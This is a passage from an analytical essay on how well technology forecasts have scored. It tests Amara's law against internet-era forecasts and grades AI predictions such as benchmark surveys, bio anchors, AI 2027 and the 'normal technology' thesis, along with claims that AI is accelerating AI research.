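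The collection can't show whether predictions tend to come true early or late, because most of them had no clear date and Arb filled one in from the average of the same author's dated predictions.

### Testing Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, observed that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People often apply this to the internet, and it seems right, since investors expected too much in 1999 and online shopping later became very large.

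A common explanation is that people expect technologies to grow by a fixed amount each year, when they grow by a percentage. Suppose sales are $10 million and grow by 30% a year, but a forecaster expects them to rise by $5 million a year. After two years the forecast is too high, at $20 million against actual sales of $16.9 million. It is slightly too low after five years, at $35 million against $37 million, and far too low after ten, at $60 million against $138 million.

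As Amara put it, however, the law is almost impossible to disprove. He didn't say where the short run ends, so anyone can choose the dividing line after seeing the results. A fairer test uses forecasts that the same people made at the same time for a nearer and a more distant date. If the law is right, the nearer forecasts should be too high and the more distant ones too low. An error in the opposite direction at either date would count against the law, and so would finding that the direction depended on when people made the forecast rather than on how far ahead they looked.

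Five sets of forecasts in the internet record and the studies above allow this test.

| Forecast | Nearer date | More distant date |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, August 2000: US online shopping | 2000: too low (ratio 0.87) | 2003: too high (1.26) |
| Gartner, early 2000: online trade between businesses | 2000: slightly too low (0.93) | 2004: too high |
| Expert panel, 1994: European homes with broadband | 2005: too low (below 0.75) | 2010: much too low (about 0.3) |
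| Technology Futures, 2002: connection speeds people need | 24 Mb/s: too early | 100 Mb/s: too early |
| Kurzweil, 1999: many technologies | 2009: about half true | 2019: mostly too optimistic |

None of the five fits Amara's law. The European experts underestimated broadband in the long run, as Amara would expect, but also in the short run. Forrester and Gartner made the opposite mistake to the one he described. Their forecasts were a little too low at first and much too high later, because they projected high percentage growth, rather than straight-line growth, while actual growth was slowing down. (The ratios for Forrester and for Gartner's nearer date use the firms' own later figures.)

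The five are a small sample, and two come from the same boom. Defining the short run as ten years would put both of Forrester's dates inside it, but then the firm's forecast for 2000 should also have been too high.

The rest of the internet record fits Amara's law no better. Most retail forecasts were for three to five years ahead, so under the law they should all have been wrong in the same direction. But the forecasts from 1997 were too low, most of those from 1998 to 2008 were too high, and those from the 2010s were too low again. The productivity forecasts were all for ten years ahead, and they went from too low in the 1990s to too high by 2003. In both cases the direction of the error depended on when people made the forecast. Mullins likewise found no tendency for longer forecasts to err on one side, although she studied only events that had happened and lead times of at least ten years.

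The law may still describe how public opinion changes, with enthusiasts expecting too much during a boom and other people expecting too little after the crash. But a claim about different people at different times doesn't tell anyone how to correct a particular forecast. The law also leaves out the years before the boom, when forecasters expected too little of the internet.

The long-run half of Amara's law remains mostly untested for the internet, because research firms rarely published figures for twenty years ahead. Even after 33 years, over half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts looked too optimistic. People usually apply the law to technologies that succeeded, rather than to ones that haven't, such as human hibernation, and it is easy to find someone who underestimated a success.

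### How many independent cases there are

The seventeen retail forecasts seem enough for a rough base rate. Compared with the Census totals, eight were too high and nine too low. But their errors aren't independent, so each extra forecast adds less information than the first.

Statisticians use a simple formula for data that come in groups:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts, m is the average number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. Every forecast counts in full if ρ is 0, while each group counts as a single forecast if ρ is 1.

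The retail forecasts fall into roughly three groups, from 1997, 1998 to 2008, and the 2010s. All but one forecast missed in the same direction as the rest of its group, so the correlation within groups (ρ) must be high. With 17 forecasts in three groups, the average group size (m) is about 5.7. A correlation of 0.5 then gives an effective sample of about five, and a correlation of 1 gives three.

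Three cases say very little about a base rate. Suppose that before looking at the record, we think every rate of over-prediction from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If k of n independent cases turn out too high, the updated belief about the rate is a Beta distribution:

rate of over-prediction ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with an average of (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The table shows the result for the retail forecasts. The range in the last column has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

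| How the forecasts count | Too high | Average rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeen independent forecasts | 8 of 17 | 47% | 26% to 69% |
| Three episodes | 1 of 3 | 40% | 7% to 81% |
| Four episodes, with 2003–08 separate | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

With only three episodes, the record is compatible with forecasters being too high anywhere from one time in ten to four times in five. Dividing the years differently changes the average by ten percentage points but hardly narrows this range. The calculation also uses the Census totals as the outcome, although much of the apparent over-prediction from 2003 to 2008 came from travel sales, which the Census Bureau leaves out. If we count those years as a separate episode in which forecasts were too low, then forecasts were too high in one of four episodes, and the average falls to 33%.

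Forecasts of internet users, data traffic and productivity add some evidence, but less than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the same surge and crash affected most of them. An analyst who missed the web's coming growth in 1995 would have underestimated both users and sales.

The larger collections have a milder form of this problem. Mullins's 435 forecasts come from 16 documents, so m is about 27. A correlation of only 0.1 between forecasts in the same document would reduce the effective sample to about 120. That is still far more than three, and the forecasts cover many technologies. Mullins's collection would be the better source for a base rate of over-prediction if its timing figures didn't leave out so many of the events.

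### Why the errors changed direction

One explanation is that forecasters extend recent growth into the future, so their forecasts are too low when growth is speeding up and too high when it is slowing down. This fits the retail forecasts of 1997 and 2000. It also fits the productivity forecasts, which adjusted to the latest figures so slowly that economists came to expect fast growth just as it was ending. The National Academies advise forecasters to check that their historical data are current, particularly in fields like information technology. In 1997, the web had far more shoppers than even year-old data showed.

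The forecasts of the 2010s don't fit that explanation, because someone who extended the trend would have been nearly right. A slightly broader explanation, that forecasters misjudged how quickly growth would slow, covers both periods. They expected too little slowing in 2000 and too much in the 2010s. This explanation fits the record better, partly because it is vaguer and doesn't predict which of the two errors a forecaster will make.

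Commercial interest is a plausible partial explanation for the errors. Research firms sold their reports to companies that wanted to hear about huge markets. New Space Economy notes that companies publish market forecasts to help raise money and attract customers. In 2000, two academic sources without such an interest, Joel Steckel and the Wharton panel, were more accurate than the research firms.

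But the firms' forecasts were too low in 1997 and in the 2010s and too high during the boom, while their commercial interest stayed much the same, so that interest can't explain why the errors changed direction. The economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey weren't selling productivity, and their errors changed direction too. Perhaps clients wanted exciting numbers in 2000 and cautious ones later, but then the clients' mood would mostly explain the change. Commercial interest probably made the errors during the boom larger. It may also have helped false figures survive, as when network engineers kept quiet about the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days.

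Shocks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as the 2008 recession and the pandemic, explain some of the errors. Other fields have had similar surprises. According to New Space Economy, a 2002 review found that American energy forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often underestimated events outside their models, such as people saving energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. A shock also affects every forecast that covers the year it happens, which helps explain why forecasts from the same years tend to be wrong together.

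But shocks can't explain all the errors. No surprise of that size happened between 2011 and 2019, yet Forrester's forecasts were repeatedly too low. The crash of 2000 was itself partly a product of inflated forecasts, which had encouraged much of the investment that collapsed.

Misjudged growth seems to be the main cause of the forecast errors, though shocks and commercial interest made some of them larger. This makes it risky to adjust a new forecast by the size of the last error. In August 2000, Forrester expected online sales of $38.8 billion that year, more than five times what it had forecast in 1997. Raising its $144 billion forecast for 2003 by the same factor would have given about $775 billion, but Forrester later counted only $114 billion.

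## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

The famous early forecasts about AI were mostly too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which makes the delay ratio 4. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. In 1970 he expected such machines in about 1994, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

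Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such quotations to their sources, to see whether AI's early hype is a reason to discount later forecasts. Some were unfair to the people quoted. People often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

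A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence, because nobody picked out the answers for being wrong. Of those who replied, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly six in ten therefore expected them by 2022, which was too early.

But this was mostly a single episode. Muehlhauser found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that afterwards few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that did one narrow job, such as configuring orders for new computers. So anyone who says that forecasters have repeatedly overhyped human-level AI is mainly counting the same small group of researchers several times. Their failure is a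 reason for some caution, but we can't use it to estimate the likely error in a current forecast.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest AI forecasts to grade. In 2022 forecasters greatly underestimated future scores. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

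| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The four questions aren't independent, though, since anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong.

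The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but across all the questions settled so far, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, which assume either that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

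Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI in 2025, starting around the end of 2024. Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. The table shows the median forecasts and the results that Epoch AI reports. The last column divides the expected improvement by the actual improvement, because a ratio of the scores themselves hides errors when scores are already close to 100%.

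| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

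The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, although some respondents answered before the organisers had added it. Respondents underestimated progress on four benchmarks, slightly on some and clearly on others, and overestimated it on one. On Cybench, several had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. This was a mistake about how companies behave more than about AI. On SWE-bench, many expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as they had on earlier benchmarks, but progress slowed before that point.

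Forecasts may have improved since 2022 partly because of who was making them. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and looked only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants looked two or three years ahead and many weren't AI specialists. Skilled forecasters still made different mistakes in 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark.

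### Mathematical proofs in 2026

FrontierMath was the exception for Cotra, and AI's progress in mathematics has surprised forecasters more than once. About a week after she registered her forecasts, the best FrontierMath score jumped from about 2% to 24%. Her later forecasts for the end of 2026 listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't manage. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She expected to be right about roughly four of the five, so she gave AI about a 20% chance of writing such a paper.

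AI did it months before the deadline. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Either result would be a major paper for a human researcher.

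Cotra said to expect one miss in five, so this isn't evidence that she was overconfident. Most of her other forecasts for 2026 aren't due until 31 December. She predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she was roughly extending the trend. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which would take it to about 167 by the end of December. Evidently, a smooth index can be easy to forecast even in a year when individual achievements surprise forecasters.

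### Revenue and other effects on society

The people who answered AI Digest's survey were unusually optimistic about AI, but their median forecast of $16 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about half the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew 4.8-fold during the year, while many respondents said they were extrapolating from growth of two or three times a year.

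The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Cotra thinks the starting figure matters more for her own forecast, which was about $17 billion, or 3.8 times the figure she used. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, roughly 20% below the outcome.

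The survey's forecast ratio of 0.53 is close to the 0.57 for Jupiter's 1997 forecast of online shopping in 2000. Analysts corrected for that mistake, and their next forecasts were much too high. So forecasters who underestimated AI revenue in 2025 may not be underestimating it now. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion a year, and her 20th and 80th percentiles are $60 billion and $300 billion.

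Sceptics have also made forecasts that can be checked. In November 2024, the writer Ed Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the companies' accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue grew by 15% and 23% at Google's parent company, and by 17% and 18% at Microsoft. Zitron gave no date for his claim about Meta, so a generous grader could call it open, but nothing in the figures supports it yet. He is only one sceptic, and Luu chose him because so many people cite him, so his record can't represent sceptics in general.

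Revenue is a poor guide to other effects. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these answers is 0.26, about the same as for saying 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score it.)

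The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, covers a wider range of events. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. For 2025 alone, it counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

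The forecasts have been much better at predicting what AI companies would do than what investors or governments would do. With half credit for partial hits, predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics have only four predictions each, so their scores could easily change.

The forecasters say that their misses were mostly right about direction and wrong about timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and it took until about 2022. But a prediction that something will happen within a year can only fail by being too early, so this record, like Kahn and Wiener's list, can't show where the forecasters were too cautious.

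The grades also depend on how generous the grader is. The State of AI Report predicted that a backlash against data centres would affect the 2026 elections, and graded this a partial hit because data centres became a campaign issue. A stricter grader might have called it a miss.

### Cars, robots and other machines

Forecasts about machines in the physical world have instead been too optimistic. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company has sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight. He has reviewed them every January since. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic".

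Most of his predictions name a year before which something will not happen. In Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked seven of them as settled before their dates and had 19 left. The settled ones include these:

- Electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, and the best quarter, just before a tax credit ended, reached 10.5%.
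- Driverless taxis would serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.
- Robots that help old people wash and get out of bed, and robots that carry a parcel from the van through the front door, would arrive no earlier than 2028. Brooks knows of no solid demonstration of either.

This record somewhat overstates his forecasting skill, because a "no earlier than" prediction is right however late the thing arrives. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2028" for every robot would also have done well. His predictions that something would happen by a certain date are harder to get right, and they have gone less well. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offered them have paused. He also thinks his prediction of a city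 district reserved for driverless cars by 2031 is in "grave danger".

Some of his grades are also debatable. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But these models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader might disagree. He argues that Waymo's taxis aren't driverless in the sense he meant in 2018, because staff can advise the cars remotely. He dropped this objection for the 50-city prediction, which made his forecast harder to meet, but it still looks likely to prove correct.

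Other people's forecasts for machines were much further off. Brooks recalls a 2022 report by the data firm PitchBook that predicted $1.5 billion of revenue from flying taxis in 2025. The actual figure was zero, so a ratio of forecast to outcome can't be calculated. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said that the company's supervised taxi fleet in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 that year, but a month later he gave a figure of 60. However, Waymo opened in both of the new cities it had promised for 2025.

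The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide new industrial plants would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount of 0.01 million tonnes. So these forecasters weren't generally cautious about technology.

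One likely reason is that a company can deliver a better AI model to millions of customers in a day, while each robot or carbon-capture plant needs parts, permits and people to maintain it. Machines can still spread faster than expected. Brooks didn't foresee that cumulative launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 would rise from 46 to 582 in eight years. He calls that pace very high for a complex technology, but it is about 37% a year, while AI revenue grew by 380% in 2025.

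### Why the biological anchors model gave such a late date

In 2020 Cotra published the most detailed AI timeline of its day. Her "biological anchors" model used computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, with a central date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines how accurate the model's inputs have proved. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of longer timelines.

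The model works in three steps:

- It estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches a human, using comparisons with biology. One anchor is the computing power of a human brain. Another is all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution.
- It estimates how fast "effective compute" grows. This is the amount of computation that developers can afford, multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it.
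- It works out when the second quantity will reach the first.

With a constant growth rate, the last step is simple:

years = log(required compute / current compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

The strange biological comparisons that drew most of the criticism had little effect on Cotra's forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The growth rate of effective compute mattered much more. Cotra's inputs had it growing 3.6-fold each year, but later data from Epoch AI show it growing 10.7-fold.

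Cotra was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her large error was assuming that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. The table shows how much each error matters if developers need a trillion times more effective compute, which is about the gap in her model. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the model's separate growth rate for computing power, about 2.8.

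| Growth rates used | Yearly growth factor | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, for both computing power and methods | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Actual for computing power, Cotra's for methods | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Cotra's for computing power, actual for methods | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Actual for both | 10.7 | 11.7 |

The full model is more complicated, but the pattern is the same. Correcting the progress of methods alone removes most of the error.

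Cotra based her estimate of how fast AI methods improve mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the figure to about 30%, because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Many people recommend discounting forecasts for hype, as she did, but here the discount made the forecast worse. She had acknowledged that this was the part of the model she had researched least.

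It is too soon to say that the date itself was wrong, because nobody has built the AI it refers to. Astral Codex Ten judges it against current forecasts, which may be wrong too. The researcher John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030. The original model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the current median, so it was probably overconfident even if the 2050s turn out to be right.

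### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it makes many predictions for particular months. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. If everything in the scenario took proportionally longer, the delay ratio would be about 1.5.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy around this average. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. The leading company was expected to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was smaller.

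Even the 65% depends on the averaging method. The authors grouped their predictions into categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because 7 of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure, which counts in their favour because they are grading their own predictions.

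By August 2026 their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of this improvement came from no longer counting the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss. They also acknowledged new errors. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state direction by the middle of 2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and that AI would become a much bigger public concern in polls than it has.

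The largest change came in November. AI's contribution to research speed had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that it was now five months ahead. Part of the change is probably due to better evidence from inside one company, though AI research may really have accelerated that much in three months. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up in Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would leave a much smaller lead, if any.

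### How the authors' own dates moved

Newspapers covering the scenario often treated 2027 as the year its authors expected superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year and still put the chance of a later date above 50%, because the possible dates stretch far into the future.

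The table shows the median forecasts of two *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026. Some early figures are reconstructed from forecasts of slightly different milestones.

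| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Their dates moved later during 2025, partly because of mistakes in their first model and the scenario's slow start. They moved earlier again in 2026, when AI agents became much better at programming. Since November, both have expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a somewhat narrower milestone, in 2027.

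We can't yet score these dates, but we can check how the forecasters revised them. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Lifland's date moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total, and then later twice. The economists who forecast productivity revised their numbers in the same gradual way. Kokotajlo reached a date close to 2030 much sooner, in November 2020, and has stayed within about three years of it since. Steadiness alone doesn't make a date correct, but this record is impressive if AI of this kind arrives around 2030.

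### Why full timelines are so hard to score

Every forecast date for human-level AI that has passed so far was too early. As long as such AI doesn't exist, this must be true of any date that has passed, and no forecast can be shown to be too late until the AI arrives. If it arrived in 2028, all the forecasts for 2040 and 2050 would turn out to be too late. Schwartz's 1999 list of bad internet predictions had the same weakness in reverse, because the forecasts that were too high hadn't come due yet.

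Graders can look for signs that a timeline is on course before its date arrives. The essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind. The predictions rated on track could still fail. Technology Futures' forecast of connection speeds would also have looked on track for its first few years.

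The first real test may come within months. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. The post predates METR's report but already allows for AI roughly doubling the speed of research engineering by early 2027, so a speed-up of that size wouldn't by itself prove it wrong. People may still disagree about the result, because Anthropic has sometimes written as if it thought the outcome more likely than not and sometimes less confidently, and because a company could keep its best models to itself.

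So far, accuracy on short-term forecasts hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected this later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks of the coming century. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

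## Whether transformative AI belongs in the same class as the internet

Correcting an AI timeline by the internet record makes sense only if AI and the internet are alike in the ways that make forecasts fail. The argument that they are alike has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Forecasts of general-purpose technologies share causes of error.
3. Those causes affect AI forecasts now.
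4. So the internet's error rates apply to AI forecasts.

AI meets most of the definition of a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving, and mathematicians and programmers already build on it. Most firms have barely started to use it, but that was also true of the internet in 1997. AI could still differ so much from electricity and the internet that the average for general-purpose technologies is a poor guide to its timeline.

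Forecasts of general-purpose technologies seem to share causes of error. Forecasters misjudged when growth would slow for both online shopping and productivity. But forecasters make the same mistakes about other things. The superforecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated carbon capture, which is not a general-purpose technology, by a factor of 32. The shared errors probably come from the difficulty of forecasting fast growth in general, so the internet is only one of many relevant cases.

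Some of the old causes are clearly present today. UUNet kept its traffic data private in the 1990s, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in predicting fast progress. According to Cotra, it said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which probably appealed to investors. However, METR's staff saw the private data and published their own conclusions, whereas nobody independent checked UUNet's claim against its internal data.

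Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Misjudged growth made retail forecasts too high in 2000 and too low in 2012, so the same cause can produce opposite errors. The retail record also has only about three independent episodes, which is hardly enough to establish a stable error rate to apply to AI forecasts.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best case for comparing AI to the internet. They reject the view that AI will become a superintelligence, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. A review in Jotwell, a legal scholarship journal, predicted that people would misinterpret the label.

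*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as an early stage of its spread. Models can improve very quickly while the later stages stay slow.

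Safety is one reason for the slowness. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

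Better AI would fix that fault but wouldn't remove the other limits. If a perfect diagnostic model appeared tomorrow, a hospital would still have to test it on its own patients, get approval from regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. The argument is strong because it holds even if AI is as good as its developers say.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped write a paper on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their coauthors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of test tasks. One always succeeds at the same 90%, while the other fails at random on one attempt in ten. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it handles and have people do the rest, but somebody has to check everything the second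 one does.

Reliability may be catching up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the results, and one failure in four is still too many for most unsupervised work.

The thesis is also hard to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since a single product reveals little about how AI will develop over decades. By the same reasoning, METR's report on faster progress shouldn't move them much. They call their view a worldview and accept that rival worldviews can seem obviously true to the people who hold them. A fair test would be how quickly hospitals, banks and courts adopt AI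 tools that clearly work.

### A capability that nobody has built yet

Most of the internet forecasts were adoption forecasts, while AI timelines are mainly capability forecasts. If transformative AI means AI that has already changed the economy, its date has two parts:

date of transformation = date of the capability + time it takes to spread

The internet record and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are both evidence about how long a technology takes to spread, which can matter more than when it is first built. If sufficiently capable AI were built in 2028 and took 20 years to spread, building it three years later would delay widespread use by three years, while doubling the time it took to spread would delay it by 20.

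A Superhuman AI Researcher, though, needs almost no time to spread, because the company that builds it is also its first customer and can use it the same day. AI companies already adopt their own tools quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. By comparison, broadband took about six years to go from a tenth of American homes to half.

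Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that code is an unusually easy case because mistakes show up quickly and don't kill patients, as medical errors can. That's true, but AI research is also an easy case, since it consists largely of code and experiments. They could also say that an automated researcher inside one company doesn't transform the economy until its products reach everybody else. This is a good reason to expect a gap between automating AI research and transforming the economy, but not a reason to expect the automation itself to come later.

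### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may be making AI researchers much faster, which broadband adoption didn't do for broadband engineers. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team compared progress in the year to October 2026 with earlier progress and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. It was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain this.

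Lorica notes, however, that the estimate of a doubling changes to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the report convincing but concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old pace. The case for steady acceleration relies on internal models that outsiders can't test.

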